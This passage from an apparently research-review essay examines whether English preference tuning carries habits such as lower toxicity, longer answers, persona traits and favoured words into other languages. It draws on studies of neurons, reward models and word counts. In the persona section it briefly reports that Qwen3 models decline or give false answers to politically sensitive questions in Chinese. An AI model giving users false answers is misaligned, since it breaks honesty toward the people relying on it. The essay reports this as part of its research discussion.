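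This is strong evidence that tuning in English made the models' Korean less toxic. Between the two measurements, the models were trained on no translated examples, no other model's Korean answers and no judgments by Korean raters, so none of the four look-alikes can explain the change. The experiment lacked a balanced copy, so some of the change could come from DPO in general. But general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than a point in each of four languages. The new continuations were somewhat less predictable, which makes sense, since the natural way to continue an abusive sentence is with more abuse.

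For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic, and most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch. Those first four languages had the least text in mGPT's original training data, and Li and colleagues argue that the model represents them less like English. They trace the transfer across languages to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages. They could test only languages that Perspective API supports, which excludes most low-resource ones, so the averages may overstate how well the method works across languages. Earlier studies found much weaker transfer when training models to refuse malicious requests.

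The size of the effect also depended on how much of the model the researchers trained. For the four larger models they used adapters, small sets of added weights that made up less than 2% of the trainable total. To separate this from model size, they trained BLOOM 1.7B both with adapters and in full, using the same settings and number of steps, and the adapter version stayed more toxic. The adapter may also have changed the model's English less, so this doesn't necessarily mean that less carries over to other languages with adapters.

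### A loss of variety

The finding closest to style was a side effect of the tuning, which made the continuations of four models less varied. Li and colleagues measured variety as the share of word sequences that were distinct. For two-word sequences, averaged over the 17 languages, the share fell from 0.781 to 0.660 in Aya-23, from 0.803 to 0.743 in Llama 3 and from 0.801 to 0.756 in Llama 2. It fell only slightly in mGPT, from 0.825 to 0.807, and rose very slightly in both BLOOM models.

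The English pairs favoured harmless text and had no explicit preference for repetition, but three models became noticeably more repetitive across many languages. Studies of English had already found that preference tuning narrows a model's output towards a particular style, and Li and colleagues interpret their result as a multilingual case of this narrowing. More repetition is also what we would expect if English tuning made a model overuse a few phrases in Korean.

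However, the measure doesn't identify the phrases. The models might have repeated stock expressions, or they might have had fewer ways to continue a hostile sentence once insults became unlikely. The loss of variety also doesn't match the fall in toxicity, since mGPT's toxicity fell most but it lost little variety. BLOOM 7.1B lost none, although the researchers trained it with an adapter, as they did the Llama models and Aya-23. So the effect seems to depend on the model and is only weak evidence that a particular English habit carried over.

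### Longer and better-rated answers

Yang and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 model on English preferences, using DPO on a large set of preference pairs called UltraFeedback. The average length of the model's answers across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French rose from 897.6 characters to 1,695.2, an increase of 89%.

English preference tuning almost certainly lengthened answers in at least some of the other four languages. If answers in all four had stayed the same length, English answers would have had to grow by nearly 4,000 characters on average to account for the overall increase. The carry-over ratio is unknown because there is no breakdown by language. Some of the extra length may also be useful detail rather than a rhetorical habit.

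Separate figures do exist for answer quality. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and adjusted the win rates statistically for length. The last column below divides each language's gain by the English gain. This is like the carry-over ratio, except that it measures gains against the model before DPO instead of a balanced copy.

| Language | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO | Gain in points | Gain relative to English |
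|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.02% | 17.24% | 8.22 | – |
| Russian | 3.96% | 11.05% | 7.09 | 0.86 |
| French | 4.73% | 11.56% | 6.83 | 0.83 |
| German | 3.71% | 10.17% | 6.46 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 6.34% | 11.32% | 4.98 | 0.61 |

Most of the benefit of English tuning therefore carried over to the other languages. GPT-4's verdict presumably reflects both substance and style, so these ratios don't show whether any particular rhetorical habit carried over. They do weaken the case that preference tuning teaches a model mainly about English.

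*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports a similar result for Aya-23 8B. Preference tuning on English alone improved its answers in languages absent from the tuning data. A later survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), reports the gain in these unseen languages as up to 7% after tuning on English alone and up to 19% after tuning on several languages. The transfer was stronger when the model generated new answers for scoring throughout training than when it learned from a fixed set.

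Tuning in other languages also affected the chatbot's English. Tuning on a mixture of 23 languages with only about 2,000 English examples raised the English win rate from 47.5% to 53.0%. When a developer tunes a chatbot in many languages, a habit in its English may come partly from the non-English data.

### Imitating English answers

Supervised fine-tuning on English raises the same question. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 15,000 English instructions with answers. Only about 2% of the model's original training data was in languages other than English. They then gave it instructions in English, French, Portuguese and Russian, and native or fluent speakers rated its answers to 30 instructions per language from 0 to 2.

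| Quality | English | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Answering in the right language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The form of a good answer carried over better than the facts in it. The model usually replied in the right language with fluent, coherent text, but often made up rules for American sports it had explained well in English. Some of its advice was empty. For example, when answering in Russian about how to install a window blind, it told the user to follow the instructions that came with the blind. It also occasionally invented Russian words.

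In a further test, Chirkova and Nikoulina added requests about style and format to the instructions. When asked, the model wrote in a scientific style 92% of the time and used simple words 78% of the time, in both English and Russian. It followed requests to use Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, in 92% of English cases and all Russian ones. It followed requests to format the answer as a web page in 57% of English cases but only 14% of Russian ones. Some of these percentages come from about 15 prompts, so small differences are not reliable.

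After English-only fine-tuning, a model can produce a recognisable register in Russian when the user requests it. A requested style is not a rhetorical habit, because the situation calls for it. But if an English habit failed to appear in Russian, inability to write in that style would not be the obvious reason.

How much carried over depended heavily on training choices such as data size and learning rate, which differ between developers. With only 1,000 English examples, helpfulness was still 1.60 in English but dropped to 0.94 in the other languages, where the model often used the wrong language or wrote incoherently. Training too aggressively on the full set also tied the model too closely to English.

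That experiment also gives a reason for caution about studies that use a model as the judge. GPT-3.5 gave the model trained on 1,000 examples 1.52 for helpfulness in the other languages, while the human score was 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the gap to GPT-3.5's bias towards long answers, and a judge with that bias can give higher scores to a rhetorical habit that doesn't make answers more helpful.

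Two later papers come closer to studying how a model expresses its answers. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes training models on English dialogue to express particular personality traits, then adding the resulting weight changes to a Korean and a Chinese language model. Both models shifted towards the intended personality, which the paper presents as a sign that the changes capture the trait itself and not just English ways of expressing it. This is probably the best evidence that training on English can alter how a model comes across in another language. However, the training used imitation of example dialogue rather than preference tuning, and the Korean and Chinese results come from models that received the weight changes, not from the models trained in English.

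*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) tested a model that had learned a Socratic persona, marked by probing questions, through supervised fine-tuning. The model produced such questions in 3 of 10 English scenarios and in none of the 10 German or 10 Portuguese ones. The paper concludes that the persona collapsed in those languages, but it was weak even in English, and with ten scenarios per language, a gap of three could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides evidence about whether a persona survives a change of language in general, not about the effects of English tuning specifically.

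### English taste in the reward model

English preferences can also influence a model that trains only on answers in other languages. For example, a reward model trained on English preferences might score the Korean answers used to train a Korean chatbot.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained separate reward models for each of the five languages, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. They tested the reward models on a translated version of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, on which guessing would score 50%.

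| Test language | Llama trained on that language | Llama trained on English | Qwen trained on that language | Qwen trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained reward models had higher averages in every language, but they did worse on ordinary chat in Chinese. Chat is the part of the test where manner probably matters most. There, the English-trained Llama scored 54.7%, against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one, and for Qwen the figures were 58.7% and 69.8%. Leads of 27 and 17 points on reasoning more than made up for this in the Chinese averages. In Spanish and Italian, the English-trained models were also better at chat, by 2 to 8 points.

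The comparison is also less favourable to English than it looks. The Korean and Chinese reward models learned from machine translations of English preference pairs, with the original English verdicts attached, so their disadvantage may come more from poor translation than from Korean or Chinese preferences. The test was translated from English too, so a reward model could do well on it and still reward a tone that Korean speakers dislike.

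Hong and colleagues next used their reward models to tune a chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B, separately in each language. The chatbot wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the chatbot on those pairs. With the English-trained reward model, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The English-trained reward model gave better results than the local-language one in three languages and about equal results in Chinese. A language model decided the winners, so it is unknown whether speakers of these languages would notice an improvement.

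The best evidence of what else a preference-tuned model passes on when its implicit reward is used as the judge comes from Yang and colleagues. They had their model write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Averaged over the five languages, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.27% to 16.52% after one round and to 18.24% after a second. Translating the answers into English before scoring them made results worse in all four non-English languages, possibly because translation distorted the text being scored.

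Their answers also kept getting longer, with the average rising from 1,695 characters to 2,474 after one round. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a length penalty from each score, set separately for each language so that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. With the penalty, the average still reached 2,024 characters after one round and 2,255 after two, so the judge's bias toward longer answers evidently persisted. These averages again include English, so the growth in the other languages alone is unknown.

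*CroCo*, from May 2026, describes a more recent version of this approach. Two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, each wrote 64 answers per prompt in English and six other European languages. A reward model whose preference training was all in English scored the answers. The preferred answer was the highest-scoring of the 64, and the rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average.

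Choosing the best of 64 answers can greatly magnify a judge's slight preference. Suppose that 20% of a model's German answers open with unneeded reassurance, and that the English-trained judge scores these answers half a standard deviation higher on average. If the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution, about 43% of the preferred answers would open with reassurance, compared with about 8% of the rejected ones. The DPO data would then show a strong preference for reassurance in German that no German speaker had expressed. *CroCo* uses this selection rule, but it doesn't measure such habits, and the numbers here are invented.

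*CroCo* mostly measures quality. On 498 open-ended prompts per language, with Qwen3.6 as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat its earlier version in all seven languages, with length-adjusted win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The tuned aya-3B's win rates ranged from 55.5% in English to 66.3% in Dutch. With Mistral's Magistral as the judge, EuroLLM's win rates fell to between 51.1% and 56.9%, and aya-3B lost narrowly in Danish and English. The reward model was also built on a Qwen model, so the higher win rates from the Qwen judge may partly reflect a shared bias.

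In the same paper, training EuroLLM only on English pairs changed its scores on tests of knowledge, reading and language in the six other languages by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. Training on pairs in the target language did better in four of the six. These effects are small, and they concern the model's abilities more than its style. *CroCo* reports no human evaluation.

### What speakers of other languages prefer

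An English-trained judge matters less if speakers of other languages want the same style anyway.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains human preferences over answers in several categories, one of them multilingual. The preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones by 8.7% in the general category, 10.6% in science and mathematics and 19.4% in code, but by only 3.6% in the multilingual category. This is some evidence that raters in other languages care less about length. If a chatbot's German answers are as padded as its English ones, English preferences would therefore be a more plausible explanation than German ones.

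Headings show the opposite pattern. In the multilingual category, preferred answers averaged 0.334 headings and rejected answers 0.092, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio was 2.9 in the general category and 2.2 in each of the other two. The categories had different kinds of prompts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of language. Still, English preferences don't seem necessary to explain why a chatbot puts headings in its French answers.

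Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked ten native speakers of Chinese, Russian and Arabic to choose between human and machine writing. The speakers preferred the human text only about half the time. They chose the machine text in at least two thirds of cases for Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets. The researchers also collected 100 emotional questions from a Chinese question-and-answer site, expecting the human replies to be more empathetic. Three of the four people who judged the replies preferred the machine's, and some of the human replies were mean-spirited.

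For Chinese essays, however, annotators mostly preferred the human ones and criticised the machine's as wordy, shallow and inclined to lecture. So the same speakers could like a chatbot's style in one kind of text and dislike it in another. All ten annotators were language-technology specialists, and the study didn't give English speakers the same choices. It also found formulaic structure, bullet points and a neutral or positive tone in machine text across nine languages, but these are observations of finished chatbots and don't show where the style came from.

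Two other projects provide only limited evidence on this question. *compar:IA*, the French government's voting site, warns that length, tone and formatting may sway its users' votes, but it does not compare them with English voters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared preferences in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide disagreement within every country. Its answers differed mainly in the values they expressed, and the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions were professionally translated from English, so participants reading those versions could not choose an answer written in their own language's usual style.

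On balance, the preference for some features, such as headings, seems widely shared across languages, while the preference for length may be weaker outside English. There is too little evidence to draw even tentative conclusions about reassurance or flattery.

### How far the toxicity result can stand in for a habit

None of these experiments is the two-copy test of a single habit such as flattery, lists or emoji. The finding that answers grew longer comes closest, but UltraFeedback's pairs differ in many ways besides length. The toxicity experiment is the main substitute because its pairs were all in English and targeted a single trait.

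Toxicity is a good substitute for rhetorical habits when testing whether English tuning can affect other languages. DPO on English pairs changed toxicity in the other 16 or 17 languages, so it did more than adjust the probabilities of English words. The models applied what they learned to languages they had not seen during tuning, and there is no obvious reason why they could do this with insults but not with compliments.

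The toxicity experiment is a much poorer guide to the size of the effect. The models learned to avoid toxic text, which they can do in many ways. To pick up a habit, a model has to produce something specific, such as an opening line of praise that works in Korean. Toxicity also has fairly clear counterparts across languages, while a favoured word like "delve" does not.

The training signal was also unusually strong. Every pair favoured the harmless continuation, while Juzek and Ward's raters were almost evenly split over word-heavy abstracts. Training on a preference that weak might change a model's English but have too small an effect to detect in Hindi. And continuations of 20 tokens are too short to contain most of the habits people complain about, such as a list or a reassuring close.

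Evidence on how far alignment training spreads between situations, rather than languages, is also mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey for Anthropic's interpretability team, December 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

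A small study could run the two-copy test in German and Swahili with the kind of biased reward model that Zhang and colleagues used for lists and bold text. Both features are easy to count in any language, so even a study of this size could produce a first carry-over ratio.

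## How far languages share what tuning changes inside a model

English tuning can change a model's German only to the extent that the two languages use the same parts of the model. If a model stores the idea of comforting someone once and uses it in every language, training it to comfort more in English would affect them all. But it might instead store a separate version for each language, and then English training could leave the German version unchanged. The argument's third premise, that tuning changes something common to several languages, requires at least some shared storage.

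When Anthropic asked its Claude model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal patterns of activity, called features, represented smallness and oppositeness each time. These features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features between languages, so experiments on small models may understate how much a current chatbot shares between them.

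### Keys and values in the toxicity experiment

The most detailed account of how English tuning reaches other languages comes from the toxicity experiment, and it concerns the feed-forward layers of the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, and each layer adds something to it. Call this vector the state, h. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The layer adds

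g(k₁ · h) v₁ + g(k₂ · h) v₂ + … + g(kₙ · h) vₙ

The dot product k · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, so it is large when the state matches the key. The function g keeps large positive dot products and shrinks negative ones to roughly zero. Its output, the neuron's activation, sets how much the layer adds of the value vector, which makes certain words more likely.

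English tuning can change a model's Korean through one of these neurons only if the neuron's key and value vectors are both multilingual. If the key matched only English text, the neuron would never activate on Korean text, and if the value promoted only English words, it would have little effect on the model's Korean.

Li and colleagues looked for the neurons behind toxic text in mGPT, the model whose toxicity had fallen most. They trained a simple classifier to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones using the model's final state. It was right 94.3% of the time, but labeling every comment harmless would have been right about 90% of the time. From mGPT's 196,608 value vectors, they then took the 100 closest to the classifier's toxic direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

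Everything up to this point used English, but the value vectors were multilingual. One of them promoted "corrupt", "fraud" and "conspiracy" along with the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda and the German word for politician. The keys were multilingual too, since toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons. Raising the activation of four neurons made the model continue "I want to" with sexually explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activation of all 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

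After DPO on English pairs, the 36 neurons were less active in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues conclude that English tuning made the model's Korean less toxic because it suppressed neurons that Korean text also uses.

However, suppressing these neurons may be only a small part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used the same kind of preference pairs to tune four other models. Then, in each untuned model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas full DPO lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity,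 with a net reduction.

The two studies are compatible, because Li and colleagues showed that strongly changing the activations of the 36 neurons can control toxicity, not that DPO works mainly through them. But Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested only English text, so it's unclear whether the many small shifts are as multilingual as the 36 neurons. This leaves a gap in the explanation of carry-over. A habit such as reassurance may also not depend on a small set of neurons.

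### Retrieval as a forecast

If carry-over depends on shared neurons, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They recorded mGPT's internal states for the same 200 toxic prompts in every language. They then used the state for, say, a Korean prompt to look for its English translation among the English prompts, and counted how often they found it.

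English DPO reduced toxicity more in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.732, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about 54% of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell. With so few languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, though Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 7.1B showed a similar pattern.

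The cause of the correlation is unclear, because the languages that did best on both measures had plenty of training text and also share an alphabet and many words with English. Still, retrieval requires only translated sentences and no further training, so a developer could use it to predict where English tuning will have the least effect.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Many rhetorical habits seem to belong to the character a chatbot presents, so it matters whether a model has the same character in every language. Researchers can look for such a character as a direction in the model's internal states and compare directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

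Suppose a model's state had only two numbers, and the direction for some trait was (3, 4) in English, (4, 3) in Spanish and (5, 0) in Swahili. Each vector has a length of 5. The cosine similarity between the English and Spanish directions is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and between the English and Swahili directions it is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. Real states have thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

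Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared such directions in Qwen3-32B, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model answered 50 questions in each of 31 languages, first without special instructions and then while playing each of 30 roles, such as a prisoner, a shaman or an alien. For each language, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal state during role-play from its average state during ordinary answers, which gave a direction from role-play to the assistant persona.

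The similarity between each language's direction and the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743. Two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Swahili was therefore noisier, but noise doesn't explain its low similarity to English. If the errors in separate runs are independent, correcting for them raises that similarity only to about 0.41.

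The similarity rose with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the languages, was 0.774.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Examples | Mean similarity to English | Answers that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | Spanish, German, Chinese | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 0.777 | 68% |
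| Under 0.1% | 9 | Tamil, Urdu, Swahili | 0.577 | 38% |

The model was much worse at playing roles in low-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues had used only the answers that fully played the role, so they repeated the analysis with all the answers and got the same correlation. Having a vocabulary close to that of English didn't explain the pattern either. The pattern seems to come partly from how the model divides text into tokens. Languages whose text it splits into more pieces had less similar directions, even among languages with similar shares of web text.

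The directions were also shorter in languages with a smaller share of the web, which means the model's ordinary answers differed less from its role-playing in those languages. The assistant character therefore seems weaker, as well as somewhat different, in low-resource languages.

Yoo and colleagues examined the directions with the Jacobian lens, a method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the direction was "recommendations" or "policies".

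Chinese is the main exception to the pattern. It has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to English, the lowest in its group. Its average similarity to the other non-English languages was also low, at 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese direction was the longest of all 31, so the Chinese assistant was not weak.

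Yoo and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's training may have added a distinct element to Qwen3's assistant persona in Chinese. Qwen3 models decline or give false answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and a persona built partly on following rules about such questions might differ from one built on helpfulness. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have the training data. If they are right, plentiful text in a language makes its assistant resemble the English one only when the developer hasn't tuned the model differently in that language.

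The exception may not apply to everything the model represents. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for detecting emotion in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian text. The similarity between any two languages' vectors was 0.94 to 0.96 in the smaller Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. So a model may detect that a user is upset in much the same way in Chinese and English, even if the character it answers with differs somewhat between the two.

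The persona results call for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so poor translations could have lowered the similarity in Swahili or Burmese. A language model judged the role-playing. Most of the analysis covers only Qwen3-32B, although the link with web text also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (a rank correlation of 0.834) and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). The most important limitation for carry-over is that Yoo and colleagues compared languages within finished models and didn't compare a model before and after English tuning, so the differences could already have existed in the base model.

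### Whether models work through English

A popular explanation for English-sounding habits in other languages is that chatbots compose answers in English and translate them at the end. If so, English tuning could affect every language, because the model would form much of its answer in English first.

The first evidence for this came from Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave it tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate states to see which word each would produce. The middle layers produced "flower", and the Chinese word took over only near the end. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that the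 model literally translates.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate states. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23 35B, the model with the broadest language training, and for 71% in Gemma 2 27B. Shared spelling can't explain the Mandarin figures, though it can explain a match for a Dutch word like "water", which is spelled the same in English. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it mostly did not appear for articles and prepositions.

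However, the logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same internal states, and the logit lens found the most English. A method that compared each state with the model's typical states for each language found much less. In Llama 3.1, it often favoured the language of the task where the logit lens still showed English. One possible reason for the difference is that the model's final output step is biased towards English. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which method was right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

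They also expected instruction tuning, which uses mostly English data, to shift the models' internal states towards English. They found little systematic shift in the models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. So if English tuning changes a model's German, it probably doesn't do so by making the model process German more like English.

A model can share concepts between languages without being trained on English. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Whether English made up 90% of the text or 20%, features in the middle layers responded to many languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. A model trained only on the other four languages showed the same pattern.

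Models trained on entirely different languages develop similar representations. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. The models' internal states had an average similarity of 0.78 for translated sentence pairs and 0.17 for mismatched pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. When the researchers rotated a state from the English model to align it with the German model's states and inserted it there, the German model in most cases gave the English model's answer to a factual question.

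In that comparison, the Swahili model matched the English one about as closely as the Chinese model did. All the models had learned from equivalent amounts of text, so the low similarity of the Swahili persona in Qwen3-32B is more likely to reflect scarce training data than anything about Swahili itself. But similarity after rotation is not enough for carry-over. Training the English model would not change the German one, because they share no weights. For habits to carry over within a single model, the two languages have to use the same neurons.

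### The prediction for rhetorical habits

English preference tuning should carry over strongly to well-resourced languages and weakly to others. It should also spread habits of meaning, such as comforting the user or declining a request, more than habits of form, such as using a particular word, punctuation mark or construction. The model can express a habit of meaning in many different words.

The difference between meaning and form follows from where in the model languages overlap. Languages share the most in the middle layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) applied four methods to Aya-Expanse-8B and found that language-specific information is concentrated in the later layers, closer to the choice of words. Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for words such as "the" remained largely separate for each language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*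 (2025) identified features for stylistic patterns in English. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the features specific to one language mainly affected the model's predictions in that language. Tuning that strengthened an English style feature might therefore have little effect on the model's German.

Reassurance seems to begin before the model starts its reply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a tuned model with its base model and found that tuning made concepts such as empathy appear in the internal states while the model was still reading the user's message. If several languages share those states, English tuning could make a model's replies more sympathetic in all of them. *Personality Vector* found that traits learned from English dialogue also appeared in Korean and Chinese models, which fits this explanation.

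The boundary between meaning and form isn't sharp. "Delve" is a verb, and models often go through an English-like stage before producing a verb in another language. Tuning could strengthen the idea of examining something closely, which the model would then express in German with an ordinary German verb, so the habit would carry over in meaning but not in form.

The persona directions give a rough idea of how much resource level might matter. If English tuning shifts the model's state by the same amount along the English direction in every language, the shift along another language's direction is that amount multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions. If a habit also grew in proportion to the shift along its own language's direction, the carry-over ratio would be about 0.91 for Spanish and 0.38 for Swahili.

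The actual ratios could be quite different, because a habit need not follow the persona direction, and the shift may be smaller in Swahili if Swahili text activates the relevant neurons less. *PRISM* (2026) also found that similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. It took vectors from models that call external tools and used them to change the models' behaviour. Spanish and Portuguese had the most similar vectors in all three models. But in one comparison on Qwen, the Spanish vector changed behaviour in Portuguese by 87 percentage points, while the Portuguese vector changed behaviour in Spanish by only 62. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't account for the difference.

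The prediction is about how much English tuning adds to a habit, so a released chatbot could still reassure users more often in Swahili than in German, for instance because of translated training examples. A two-copy test would count against the prediction if the carry-over ratio for reassurance were as high in Swahili as in German, or if a fixed phrase carried over as strongly as reassurance did.

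## Favoured words in other languages

If English tuning carries over mainly as meaning, a chatbot that overuses "underscore" in English should also overuse ordinary words for emphasis in German or Korean. Word counts in many languages show something like this. But the counts come almost entirely from finished chatbots, or from text that people may have written with a chatbot's help, so they are much better evidence that languages share a habit than that English tuning caused it.

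### News sentences in 34 languages

For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and split each one near the middle. Juzek gave the first half to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it in the same language to continue the sentence. Juzek then compared the model's continuations with the original second halves by counting how many of each contained a given word within a 12-word window.

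The measure of overuse is the log prevalence ratio. If m of the model's continuations and h of the human ones contain the word, out of N sentences, the ratio is

ln( [(m + 0.5) / (N + 1)] / [(h + 0.5) / (N + 1)] ) = ln( (m + 0.5) / (h + 0.5) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means that the model and the journalists used the word equally often, and 0.69 means that the model used it twice as often. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. Its value is therefore ln(5180.5 / 16.5) = 5.75, which means the model used it about 314 times as often. It appeared in roughly one in twenty of the model's continuations.

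The added 0.5 keeps the ratio finite when no journalist used the word, but it also makes the results for rare words unstable. "Revitalize" appeared in 44 of the model's continuations and none of the human ones, giving an estimated ratio of 89 to 1. A single human use would have cut that to about 30 to 1. Juzek left out words with fewer than 20 model occurrences, which removes the least reliable cases.

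### How far the languages agree

Juzek translated the 200 most overused nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language and looked for ideas that were prominent in English.

| Idea | Languages with at least one such word | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasizing or highlighting (verbs) | 24 of 34 | German "betonen", Spanish "subrayar", Polish "podkreślać" |
| Importance or priority (nouns) | 20 of 34 | Italian "importanza", Croatian "važnost" |
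| Innovative or groundbreaking (adjectives) | 18 of 34 | French "innovant", Finnish "innovatiivinen" |

These totals include English. "Subrayar" and "podkreślać" literally mean "to underline", but both are ordinary, long-established verbs, so their resemblance to "underscore" isn't evidence that the model was translating.

Verbs of emphasis were on the list of favoured words in 19 of the 21 European languages, but in only 5 of the other 13 (Afrikaans, Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Turkish). This roughly fits the prediction that English tuning carries over less to languages the model represents less like English, but Japanese and Korean had no such verb on the list despite having plenty of text. The software that splits text into words and reduces them to dictionary forms may also work less well for some of the non-European languages.

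The test is easy to pass because it requires only one match among 200 words, and Juzek accepted loose equivalents such as German "modern" for "innovative". It also lacks a baseline count of how many languages would share an idea that English-speaking chatbots don't overuse. A second, automatic test does include a comparison with chance. It used a multilingual embedding model, which represents words as vectors so that words with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language. For each of the 20 most overused English words, Juzek found the closest match among the 200 most overused words in each other language. The average similarity was 0.730, against 0.668 for random English words of the same parts of speech. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

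However, the embedding model measures similarity in meaning only roughly. It scored "emphasize" at 0.47 against its direct Dutch translation, "beklemtonen", but at 0.65 against a Dutch verb for finishing something. Errors like these probably hide some real matches.

The languages agree less at the top of their lists. The ten most overused English words include "additionally", "emphasize", "revolutionize" and "firsthand". None of the Spanish top ten translates any of the English ones, and in French only "captiver" does ("captivated"). Some of the Spanish words are ordinary plurals, such as "organizaciones", recorded as having no human uses, which looks more like a software error than a rhetorical habit. GPT-4.1 mini seems to favour a similar range of ideas across languages, but the words it overuses most differ from one language to another.

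### Other reasons for the overlap

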